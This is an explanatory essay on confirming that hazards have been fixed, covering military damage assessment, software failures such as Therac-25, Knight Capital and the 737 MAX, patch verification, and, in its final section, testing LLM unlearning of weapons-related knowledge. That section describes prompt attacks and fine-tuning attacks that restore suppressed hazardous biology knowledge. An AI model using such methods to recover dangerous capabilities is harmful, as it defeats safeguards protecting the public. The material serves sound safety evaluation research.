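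The war was over, so no decision to bomb again depended on the answer. The figures mattered for judging how well air power had worked, so both the Air Force and its critics had an interest in the result. The survey also came too late to help anyone during the campaign, including pilots trying to tell wooden decoys from real vehicles.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US ground forces advanced faster than analysts could report on the damage ahead of them. A GAO review published in 2004 listed slow damage assessment among the problems that remained. In 1991 the army had waited in Saudi Arabia for more than five weeks while analysts assessed the damage, but in 2003 it was already advancing, so a delay of even a day or two could make a report useless to the unit that had asked for it.

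### Iran's buried sites

On June 22, 2025, US aircraft and missiles struck Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Within hours, President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Enrichment plants use fast-spinning centrifuges to concentrate the kind of uranium that can fuel a reactor or, at higher concentrations, a bomb.

Two days later, news organizations reported on a leaked DIA assessment suggesting that the strikes had set Iran's program back by only a few months. The agency had marked it as preliminary and of low confidence, and the White House rejected it. The CIA director then said that new intelligence showed severe damage and that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July, a Pentagon spokesman put the setback at one to two years.

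These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different things. "Obliterated" describes physical damage. The DIA and the Pentagon were estimating recovery time, and the CIA's director was estimating how long it would take to rebuild particular facilities. Iran could lose a plant that takes years to replace and still be only months from a bomb, if it kept enough enriched uranium and had some centrifuges elsewhere.

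The DIA had low confidence in its assessment, which was a reason to wait for more evidence but did not support the opposite conclusion. The president made his statement even earlier, and it is hard to see how anyone could have met the US military's own standard for "confirmed" damage within a few hours when the plant was deep inside a mountain.

Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* (2025), an opinion piece by someone who remembers the tank dispute, accuses the DIA of repeating with Iran the mistake it made with Iraq's tanks. The comparison helps its argument less than it seems to, because although the agency's photographs did miss some damage in 1991, post-war checks found that Central Command had counted about twice as many destroyed tanks in the Republican Guard's heavy divisions as there were. Neither fact shows who was right about Fordow.

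Satellite pictures of Fordow showed holes in the mountainside where the bombs had gone in. They couldn't show the centrifuge hall far below, or the internal explosion that the military's rules require analysts to prove when assessing a bunker. Even confirming an explosion would not establish how many centrifuges it broke. The IAEA thought the damage was probably very heavy, but it inferred this from centrifuges' sensitivity to vibration.

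Destroying the plant that enriched Iran's uranium would not have destroyed the existing stock, and blocking a tunnel entrance with rubble would leave any uranium inside. The IAEA estimated that when Israel began its own attacks on June 13, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the level normally used in weapons. By the agency's yardstick, about 42 kg of this material is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. The uranium was in containers small enough to move by truck.

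Only inspectors could measure and account for this material, but Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in early July and was still keeping them away from the uranium more than a year later. In the first year, the agency missed about a dozen of its monthly checks. Its last firm figure, 440.9 kg, was for the stock before the bombing. That was still the best number available, but nobody outside Iran could confirm how much was left or where it was.

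Fighting between the United States and Iran resumed in 2026. Planners might strike a site damaged in 2025 again because the first attack had failed, because Iran had repaired the site, or because nobody could rule out either. They might also want to hit something new there, or have reasons unrelated to damage. A repeat strike alone therefore doesn't show that planners ordered it because they lacked confirmation of the earlier damage.

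### Whether strict source rules caused the repeats

The best-documented repeat strikes are those that GAO found in the 1991 air campaign. They happened because damage assessments arrived late or never arrived, and because bombing was inaccurate. GAO did not trace them to a rule that rejected good evidence from other sources. The newspaper account of the strikes on Iraq's power stations likewise mentions poor assessment but no dispute over which sources to accept.

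The Army's early practice of counting only A-10 reports is the clearest case of a strict source rule. Because of this rule, the Army accepted later evidence, such as the Air Force's F-111F videos, only after a long argument. The rule may well have caused repeated strikes too, because the Army would still have counted a tank as intact if another kind of aircraft had destroyed it. But neither Frostic nor Andrews identifies a strike that happened for this reason, and the Air Force had its own reason to send more aircraft, because its early attacks had mostly missed.

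Loosening the rule did not make the count more accurate either. As the Army accepted more kinds of evidence, its count of destroyed Republican Guard tanks rose to about twice the real number. An any-source rule would have inflated the count further, because it would have accepted every pilot's claim without a discount. Requiring a matching photograph for each claim would have prevented many false kills, but the Army would have missed tanks with small holes and perhaps bombed them again. The Army's discounts were an attempted compromise, and they might have worked if it had tested them early, on a sample of tanks whose condition it knew.

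In Iran, the long wait for confirmation is well documented, but its link to later strikes is not. The wait also has a different cause from the one in 1991, when the Army could have accepted cockpit video sooner than it did. Relaxing the standard would not have helped with the Iranian uranium, because there was no second source of comparable quality. Satellite images of trucks at a tunnel entrance are useful for deciding where to look, but they can't show how much uranium the trucks are carrying.

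## Confirming that a software hazard has been fixed

Software engineers have an advantage over the analysts who tried to judge the damage at Fordow, because they can copy a faulty program exactly, look inside it and run it as often as they like. But the program usually runs in many places, and a repair has to reach all of them.

### The chain of evidence

Suppose the chemical works fits electronic controllers to all its pumps, and the controllers' software has a fault. If the power drops out for less than a second, a controller restarts its pump even though the operator had switched it off. Confirming a repair takes six steps:

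| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power briefly and watch the pump restart | The engineers know one way to trigger the fault | Whether there are other ways |
| Change the code | Somebody acted | Whether the change worked |
| Cut the power again | This trigger no longer restarts the pump | Other triggers, and luck if the fault comes and goes |
| Test the controller's other functions | The change has not broken those functions | Functions that nobody tested |
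| Have someone independent check the work | The author's own slips are less likely to survive | Mistakes that the checker shares with the author |
| Check the code on every controller | The repair reached every pump on the list | Controllers missing from the list |

The first step helps the engineers find the bug. It also makes the third step meaningful, just as starting the identical pump next door made the start-button test meaningful.

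Faults that come and go need more tests. If a brief power cut restarts the pump only one time in ten, an unrepaired controller would pass ten tests in a row 35 percent of the time.

Safety standards require more independence in checking as the possible harm grows. DO-178C, a standard that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash, and someone other than the author has to check 30 of them. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, it sets 26 objectives and requires independent checks on two. Under IEC 61508, the more general standard for safety equipment, a different person is enough to assess the work at the lowest level of risk, but at the highest the assessor must come from a separate organization.

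Even an outside assessor can miss a mistake in the requirements if everyone works from the same document. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, write that most computer-related accidents come from requirements errors, such as failing to specify what the software should do in a particular situation. The accidents they investigated were unusual in that coding errors played a part.

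### A repair for the wrong fault

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. For X-ray treatment the machine used a very strong beam, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, far too much radiation could reach the patient. Earlier models had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

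In July 1985, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, kept pausing and displaying a message that no dose had been given. The operator resumed treatment several times, and the patient was badly burned. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected the small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, and found that a single switch error could indeed produce a wrong reading. They changed the switches and the software that read them. AECL admitted to regulators that it could only suspect the cause. In a letter that September, it nevertheless claimed that its analysis showed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or at least 100,000 times, but four of the six overdoses happened after that.

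*The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that AECL may have got this figure by combining the switch's low failure rate with those of other protections. Such calculations usually assume that failures are independent, and tend to leave out software because its failure rate is hard to estimate. Testing could not have supported the claim either, because the 3/n bound could have required billions of treatments without an overdose.

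The claim also made people discount later evidence. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained burns after treatment in December 1985, the hospital's staff considered the machine as a possible cause. But they had the September letter, and Leveson and Turner quote them as explaining that, after such an improvement, they did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned. They had also heard, wrongly, that there had been no other incidents. If someone initially thought a malfunction was as likely as all other causes combined, believing the letter would have moved their odds to 100,000 to 1 against a malfunction.

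Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses in March and April 1986. This time the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked at the console until they could reproduce the fault. It appeared only when the operator corrected an entry within about eight seconds, and AECL's engineers at first could not trigger it because they typed too slowly.

After the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, AECL found a different software fault. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, causing the program to skip a check on the turntable. An FDA official thought this fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident too, in which case the new switches had not fixed the actual cause. If each attempt has an independent 1-in-256 chance of triggering such a fault, engineers who try 20 times will fail to trigger it 92 percent of the time.

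AECL had repaired a real weakness, and that was worth doing. But it had not managed the first step, which was to make the machine produce an overdose before the repair, so it had no test to show that the repair prevented one.

Engineers who can't reproduce a fault can still add a safeguard that works whatever the cause. AECL's 1987 plan included a separate circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Engineers can test such a circuit by exposing it to too much radiation, without knowing what might cause the excess in use.

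### One server out of eight

Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, used a program called a router to split large orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router still contained a feature that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on eight servers to replace that feature. The new code worked, but a technician missed one server, so the old feature remained there.

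According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), no second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. On August 1, orders meant for the new code reached the eighth server and activated the old feature. This feature should have stopped sending small orders once it had filled the large order. But programmers had moved the function that made it stop, and according to Feldman's summary of the SEC order, nobody retested the code afterwards.

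Knight sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), it ended up with unwanted positions in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it.

A spot check of one randomly chosen server would have had a 7-in-8 chance of missing the problem, and a check of four would still have had an even chance of missing it. Comparing the files on all eight servers would have revealed it and taken almost no effort.

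Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old feature by name, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff mistook the incomplete installation of the new code for a fault in the code itself, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old feature on those servers too and increased the losses.

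One lesson the law firm WilmerHale lists in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that firms need controls to halt a system that starts to behave abnormally. Like the Therac-25's shutdown circuit, such a control doesn't require anyone to have found the fault first.

### Returning the 737 MAX to service

In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes in less than five months killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The software did what its designers had specified, so checking the code against its requirements would not have found the hazard.

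After the first crash, the FAA had let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and had told airlines to instruct pilots in how to respond if the nose went down by itself. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its working life of several decades. Given that estimate, waiting a few months for the software may have looked acceptable. The second crash came before the software was ready.

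The FAA grounded the 737 Max for 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020). The FAA's review identified six design issues and one maintenance issue. Only three of the six design issues were about MCAS alone, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*. In the revised design, MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome its commands.

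The FAA required several kinds of evidence for these changes. Boeing had to analyze what would happen if each part failed and to test the new software in simulators. FAA pilots then flew the aircraft for three days in the summer of 2020, and pilots from the American, Canadian, Brazilian and European authorities evaluated the new training. The FAA also published its proposed requirements for comment before making them final.

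On the day the FAA lifted the grounding order, it stressed that approving the design did not clear any individual aircraft to fly, according to AINonline's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020). Airlines first had to install the new software on each aircraft, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's training program. In its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the FAA said its own staff would inspect in person each aircraft built during the grounding. Business Traveler's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020) puts the number of these aircraft at about 450. Knight had skipped individual checks on eight servers.

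The FAA had to confirm the repair mainly by understanding how the crashes had happened and showing that the new design prevented the same failure. It could not rely on counting safe flights, because showing a low enough crash rate would have taken tens of millions of flights with passengers on board.

Only part of the 20 months went to confirmation, because much of it was spent finding and repairing faults. The best argument for the delay is that in June 2019, FAA pilots testing in a simulator found a different flight-computer fault that could also push the nose down. If the FAA had accepted the MCAS repair that spring, the aircraft would have returned to service with this second fault.

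The benefit of the four and a half months between the test flights and the end of the grounding is less clear. The training evaluation was useful, since the crews in both crashes had struggled to understand what was happening, but nothing found in those months was as serious as the June 2019 fault. Still, each aircraft carries well over a hundred people, and the main cost of waiting was money, so the FAA could reasonably accept months of delay for even a small reduction in the chance of another crash.

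The confirmation covered only the hazards on the FAA's list. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place, a defect that a review of the flight-control design would not be expected to catch.

### When a patch leaves the hole open

Security flaws are harder to confirm as fixed because attackers look for ways around the repair. In July 2025, Microsoft released patches for two flaws in SharePoint, its program for sharing documents within an organization. On July 20, it announced in *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) that attackers were breaking into SharePoint servers using a variant of one of those flaws, and the variant had no patch yet.

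An organization could therefore have installed the first patches the day they came out, kept accurate records of doing so, and still been exposed two weeks later. TechNadu's *Microsoft Issues Critical Alert on SharePoint Server Flaws CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771* reports that Microsoft soon released further updates, which it said had more robust protections than the first.

Even the second set of updates did not secure a server that attackers had already entered. They could have copied the secret keys that the server uses to recognize trusted data, and a patch doesn't change those keys. Nick Hyatt of the security firm GuidePoint told CRN, in *‘Patching Is Not Enough’ With Microsoft SharePoint Server Attacks*, that an attacker with the old keys still has access to a patched server. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace the keys. Replacing them only before patching would be risky,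 since an attacker could use the unpatched flaw to steal the new ones.

Calling a SharePoint server "fixed" could mean that its owner had installed a patch, that the patch had removed the vulnerability, or that intruders could no longer get in. Only the last of these mattered to the servers' owners, but an installation record is direct evidence only that the patch was installed.

### CISA's deadlines and the proof it accepts

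In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian agencies' computers, issued new patching rules in *BOD 26-04*. Deadlines depend on whether people outside the agency can reach the system, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control.

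The answers can combine in 16 ways. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sorts them into five groups:

| Deadline | Example of a flaw in this group |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a search for signs of intrusion | In the catalog, and gives total control |
| 3 days | Not in the catalog, but exposed, easy to automate and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalog |
| 60 days | On an internal system, easy to automate, gives partial control |
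| Next scheduled upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which any three of the four factors trigger the three-day deadline. Federal deadlines used to average two to three weeks. CISA shortened the most urgent ones partly because AI can help attackers find and use flaws faster. At one agency CISA examined, only 1 percent of flaws would need a repair within three days, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. This is a sensible use of limited effort, as long as the agency classifies its systems correctly.

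Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the full set of deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline yet. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch.

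CISA gets its evidence from automated reports to a shared dashboard and from scans of agencies' networks. It normally expects agencies to apply the specific patch for a flaw, and those that have severe difficulty doing so must contact CISA. The search for signs of intrusion is new, and it addresses the problem of the stolen SharePoint keys because it can show whether someone got in before the patch.

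CISA's two main sources, the dashboard and its scans, both have gaps. According to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), the dashboard is useful only if agencies keep it up to date, and many of them block the addresses that CISA scans from. A blocked scan is inconclusive until the agency unblocks the scanner.

FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for US government use, has also changed its evidence rule to match the directive. FedRAMP (2026) says the monthly scans that most certified services rely on are insufficient. A company that scans monthly and repairs a flaw on the third day waits about two weeks on average for the next scan to confirm the repair. FedRAMP also requires companies to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't.

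### Records, scans and tests

The easiest evidence of a patch to collect is a record of which version each computer has. These records help find computers that somebody forgot, but they depend on a complete inventory. This became an urgent problem in October 2026, when attackers began using two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. CISA gave agencies three days, from October 26 to October 29, to repair them. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* explains that PHP is often part of other software, so an agency may run it without knowing, and an inventory that lists only the other software would not show that anything needs repair.

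Records can also wrongly suggest that a hazard remains. PHP's maintainers issued emergency repairs for some older versions that they no longer normally support, and software suppliers often repair an old version without changing its main version number. An official who checks only that number may order a repair that has already been made. The opposite error happens when someone installs the new files but nobody restarts the program, so the computer keeps running the old version.

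Somebody also has to make the record honestly and correctly. In October 2026 the FBI removed a contractor over a breach that exposed personal details of thousands of its employees. The Straits Times' *Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* reports that an FBI official told Reuters the contractor had not installed a patch issued specifically to secure the system. In ITPro's *Accenture contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI breach*, a security adviser recommends that contracts should require suppliers to prove they have installed critical patches, and should give customers the right to check.

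A scan is harder for the person responsible to get wrong or make up. Some scans probe a computer from outside, while others log in and read the installed versions. Open Exam Prep's *15.2 Updates, Patching, and Vulnerability Management* notes that logging in catches vulnerable software bundled with another program, which a probe from outside can miss. But a scan that reads version numbers, much like the version record, can't show whether a patch works. Both would have reported no problem on a SharePoint server with the first July patches, and their agreement would have added no evidence about whether the patches worked.

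In a functional test, the tester runs a harmless form of the attack and checks whether the server refuses it. This is closer to what the owner wants to know, and it works even if the version number is misleading. It can disrupt a live system, though, so engineers may prefer to run it on a copy. It also covers only the attacks the tester thought of. A test for the original SharePoint flaw could have found no problem on a server that was still vulnerable to the variant. Testing for a flaw also can't reveal an intruder who has a stolen key and no longer needs the flaw to get in.

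The best combination of checks depends on which claim is in doubt. Records and logged-in scans can show that a patch is present on every known computer, functional tests can show that it blocks particular attacks, and a search of the logs may show whether someone got in earlier.

Failing to find a working attack is weak evidence that a flaw is harmless. According to UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities*, researchers discovered two flaws in PHP, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody knew a practical way to exploit them. Two years later, in 2026, a security firm found a way with the help of an AI model.

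### How often fixes fail

Published figures cover missing repairs better than failed ones. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes a Verizon report which found that organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a full repair was 43 days. These figures don't measure how many patches failed to fix the flaw, or how often organizations rescanned because an earlier scan gave no usable result.

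Google's security researchers found that at least nine of 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers were using in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that had already been patched. The sample included only flaws that attackers had succeeded in using, and an incomplete patch gives attackers a good place to start, so the finding doesn't show that half of all patches fail. Still, it suggests that SharePoint was not an isolated case and that testing for close variants is worth the effort.

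For ordinary patches, the most common problem seems to be that nobody has installed them, and a good inventory with automatic version checks deals with that cheaply. The slower and more expensive tests are better kept for the few flaws that would do great harm. CISA's directive similarly calls for a search for intruders only in the most urgent cases.

### Releasing a fix in stages

Waiting for complete evidence that a repair works leaves the original hazard in place, but installing the repair everywhere at once may spread a new fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. In a staged rollout, a company installs a change on a small share of its machines, watches them, and continues only if they work properly.

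Suppose a company has 10,000 servers and a patch with a 2 percent chance of crashing every server it reaches. If the company installs the patch everywhere immediately, the expected loss is 200 servers (2 percent of 10,000). If it tries the patch on 100 servers for a day first, and any crash would show up by then, the expected loss falls to two.

Staging leaves the other 9,900 servers unpatched and open to break-ins for another day. If a break-in is ten times as bad as a crash, staging is worthwhile when each unpatched server has less than a 0.2 percent chance of a break-in that day. At exactly 0.2 percent, the company can expect about 20 break-ins, which do as much harm as the 198 crashes it avoids.

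The first stage provides better evidence that a patch does no damage than that it closes the hole. Crashes are obvious, but if nobody attacks the 100 patched servers that day, they would survive even with a useless patch. To test whether the patch closes the hole, the company has to attack the servers itself, harmlessly. A small first stage can also miss rare faults.

Knight had installed its new code in stages, a few servers at a time over several days. This gave it no warning, because no orders used the new code until August 1 and no one checked that all eight servers had received it. The return of the 737 MAX was better designed. Airlines brought back their aircraft gradually, and Boeing planned to monitor every MAX flight around the clock, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020).

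Attackers exploit some flaws too quickly for owners to install the patch in stages. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts to use the PHP flaws within 45 minutes of their announcement, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* reports that officials advised anyone who couldn't update immediately to take their systems offline. CISA's directive encourages similar measures for other flaws by allowing more time once a system is off the internet. While the system is offline, the owner can try the patch on a few servers without leaving the rest open to attack, but nobody can use the website.

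## Testing whether an AI model has lost a dangerous ability

The engineers who repaired the pump controllers could read the program and find the lines that restarted a pump. Nobody can yet do the same with a large language model, because its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers set by training, and none of them can be read as an instruction for making a virus more infectious. Developers mostly have to judge a model's abilities from its answers, but a model can stop giving dangerous answers while its weights still contain the information needed to produce them.

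### Knowledge that stays in the weights

A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can make a model refuse certain requests, but it often changes little about the model's underlying abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites the argument that safety fine-tuning tends to put a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact.

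Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest how this might happen. Training adjusts the weights that contributed to the model's latest output. Once unlearning has switched off the part of the network that produces hazardous answers, that part no longer contributes to the output, so further unlearning can't change it. Later training can switch it back on. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits their results from hundreds of small experiments, in which almost every method suppressed the target material at first and retraining usually restored it immediately.

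Under the strict definition in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), a fact has been removed only if the model's weights after unlearning don't depend in any predictable way on what the fact was. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model unlearns this, its weights should not differ predictably from what they would have been if the year had been 1949 and the model had learned and then unlearned that instead. A model that has only learned to say "I don't know" fails this test, because its weights still depend on which year was true.

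### Two routes to removal

Unlearning after training is the less expensive option. Some methods run training in reverse on hazardous texts to make the model less likely to produce them, while training normally on harmless texts to protect its other abilities. Others train the model on wrong answers. A widely studied method called RMU scrambles the model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up.

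The other approach is to filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of these documents to a second model, which classified them as hazardous or not. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology.

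Filtering out whole documents discards some useful text, since an otherwise harmless article may contain one hazardous passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens, the word fragments that models read. It also reports that most leading AI developers do some basic filtering.

A third approach divides the training data into separate portions, so that a later deletion requires retraining only on the affected portion. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) says that this gives verifiable guarantees that the model has not seen the deleted data, but is no use for a model that has already been trained.

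Whichever method a developer uses, the model still needs testing. Even a model trained on filtered data may have the ability, because filters miss some documents and models can combine facts that are harmless on their own.

### Question sets

The usual first test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25 percent. If a model's score falls from 70 percent to 26 after unlearning, that is evidence that it no longer picks the right answers to these questions in this format.

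The test has so many questions that a model guessing at random would rarely score more than about 2.4 percentage points from 25 percent. But this precision doesn't help if the model still has the knowledge and has only stopped showing it. A score far below 25 percent would suggest that it does, since a model needs some knowledge to avoid the right answers so consistently.

WMDP can also give false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, without any knowledge of biology. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Even so, when they trained models on deliberately false biology texts, scores often went up. They suspect the texts made the models better at exploiting such shortcuts.

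Even a perfect set of questions like these would test only factual knowledge. Making a weapon also takes practical skill and planning, which WMDP doesn't measure.

### Asking in other ways

Testers can rephrase the questions, add related material or try prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) did this with five unlearning methods on two models. One of the models scored 25 percent on the WMDP biology questions after treatment with RMU and 26 percent after a method called SimNPO, so by these scores alone the two methods looked equally effective. Under the most successful alternative form of questioning, the RMU version scored 28 percent and the SimNPO version 60 percent, not far below the original model's 69.

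Varied questioning therefore supports a stronger claim, that none of the approaches the testers tried brings out the knowledge. Other approaches might still do so, and testers can't try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible prompts of just 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

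Conversation may also be the wrong setting for the test. *K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates unlearning in models deployed as agents, notes that methods for altering a model's weights are generally based on the assumption that a set of questions and answers is enough to reveal any remaining knowledge.

RMU did well on the first model, but the hazardous knowledge may have been hard to extract because RMU had damaged so much else. Diamant and colleagues also wrote 100 safe questions on neighboring topics for each subject. The original model answered all the biology questions correctly, but the RMU version answered only 26 percent correctly, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 60 to 40 percent. On the second model, RMU left the general score almost unchanged and held the hazardous score after extraction to 36 percent, but the score on neighboring biology still fell from 98 to 47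 percent. The drops in the biology scores are far too large to be explained by the small number of questions.

### Examining internal states

Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's internal activity. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the right answer from that activity as the model processes a question. If the probe succeeds where the model's own answers fail, the model still contains the information.

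A failed probe proves much less than a successful one, because a probe reads the activity that one question produces, not the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, even though others have extracted the knowledge from such models with the right prompts.

Measuring changes inside a model can help distinguish one that has lost its knowledge of a single subject from one that has broken down. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured internal changes in 11 treated versions of a model and then retrained them. Versions that had changed mainly on the hazardous topic quickly recovered much of what they had lost, about 27 percentage points after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. Versions that had changed on every topic recovered little, but only because they no longer worked properly, so someone who saw only the retraining results could have mistaken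 them for the safest.

### Retraining the model

If unlearning only hides hazardous knowledge, a little further training should bring it back. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to the same model, saved several versions from each, and attacked all 65 versions in 11 ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's weights or internal activity. The table gives results for the best version from five of the methods.

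| Method | WMDP biology score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself | Quality of longer answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
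| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The retraining attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Only TAR resisted the attacks, but it had ruined the model's ability to write fluently, so nobody would want to release the resulting model. The tests used only one model of modest size, but the results are so lopsided that I would not expect them to reverse on another model.

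Retraining could raise a model's score by teaching it the knowledge again rather than by revealing knowledge it had kept. This is unlikely with 128 examples, and Deeb and Roger designed a test that addresses it more directly. They had a model unlearn sets of facts that have little to do with each other, such as the years of twentieth-century events. Then they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts, 628 questions, and tested it on the remaining 157. Learning the year of one event doesn't help a model guess the year of an unrelated one, so if its score rises on the facts left out of retraining, it must still have held them.

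For facts learned in pretraining, models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model achieved after the same retraining. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone scores 25 percent. If the original model scored 60 percent, for example, 88 percent of that would be 52.8 percent, which is about 79 percent of the way from 25 to 60 percent.

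Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on facts that the model had learned only recently, in fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods worked well on these facts, with less than 35 percent of the accuracy coming back. Researchers who insert made-up facts into a model and then test whether unlearning removes them may therefore get results that are too optimistic.

The test might also miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network, because retraining on some might not reveal the others. It is also hard to test skills this way, because nobody can divide the ability to write computer code, for example, into independent pieces, retrain the model on some and test it on the rest.

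When testers fail to recover the knowledge, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough training settings. *DETER* (2026), which studies a way to suppress abilities during pretraining, likewise cites evidence that stronger retraining greatly reduces the durability that earlier papers reported. Sondej and colleagues developed a method that withstood retraining better than TAR, but tested it only on models with up to about a billion weights.

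### How filtered models held up

Filtered models were much harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 305 million tokens of hazardous-topic text over about 10,000 steps, and the models still substantially resisted relearning the material. The researchers reported more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous topics soon restored the knowledge that the best of those methods had suppressed, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

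*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much computing power it takes to recover an ability that data filtering was meant to remove from models trained on protein sequences. It cites earlier work on language models in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other methods.

A different weakness of filtering is that models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models did well, even though they had never learned the material in training. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous topics, made models worse at using the supplied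 text. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method did alone, but no combination withstood an attack that retrained the model and then supplied the text with the questions.

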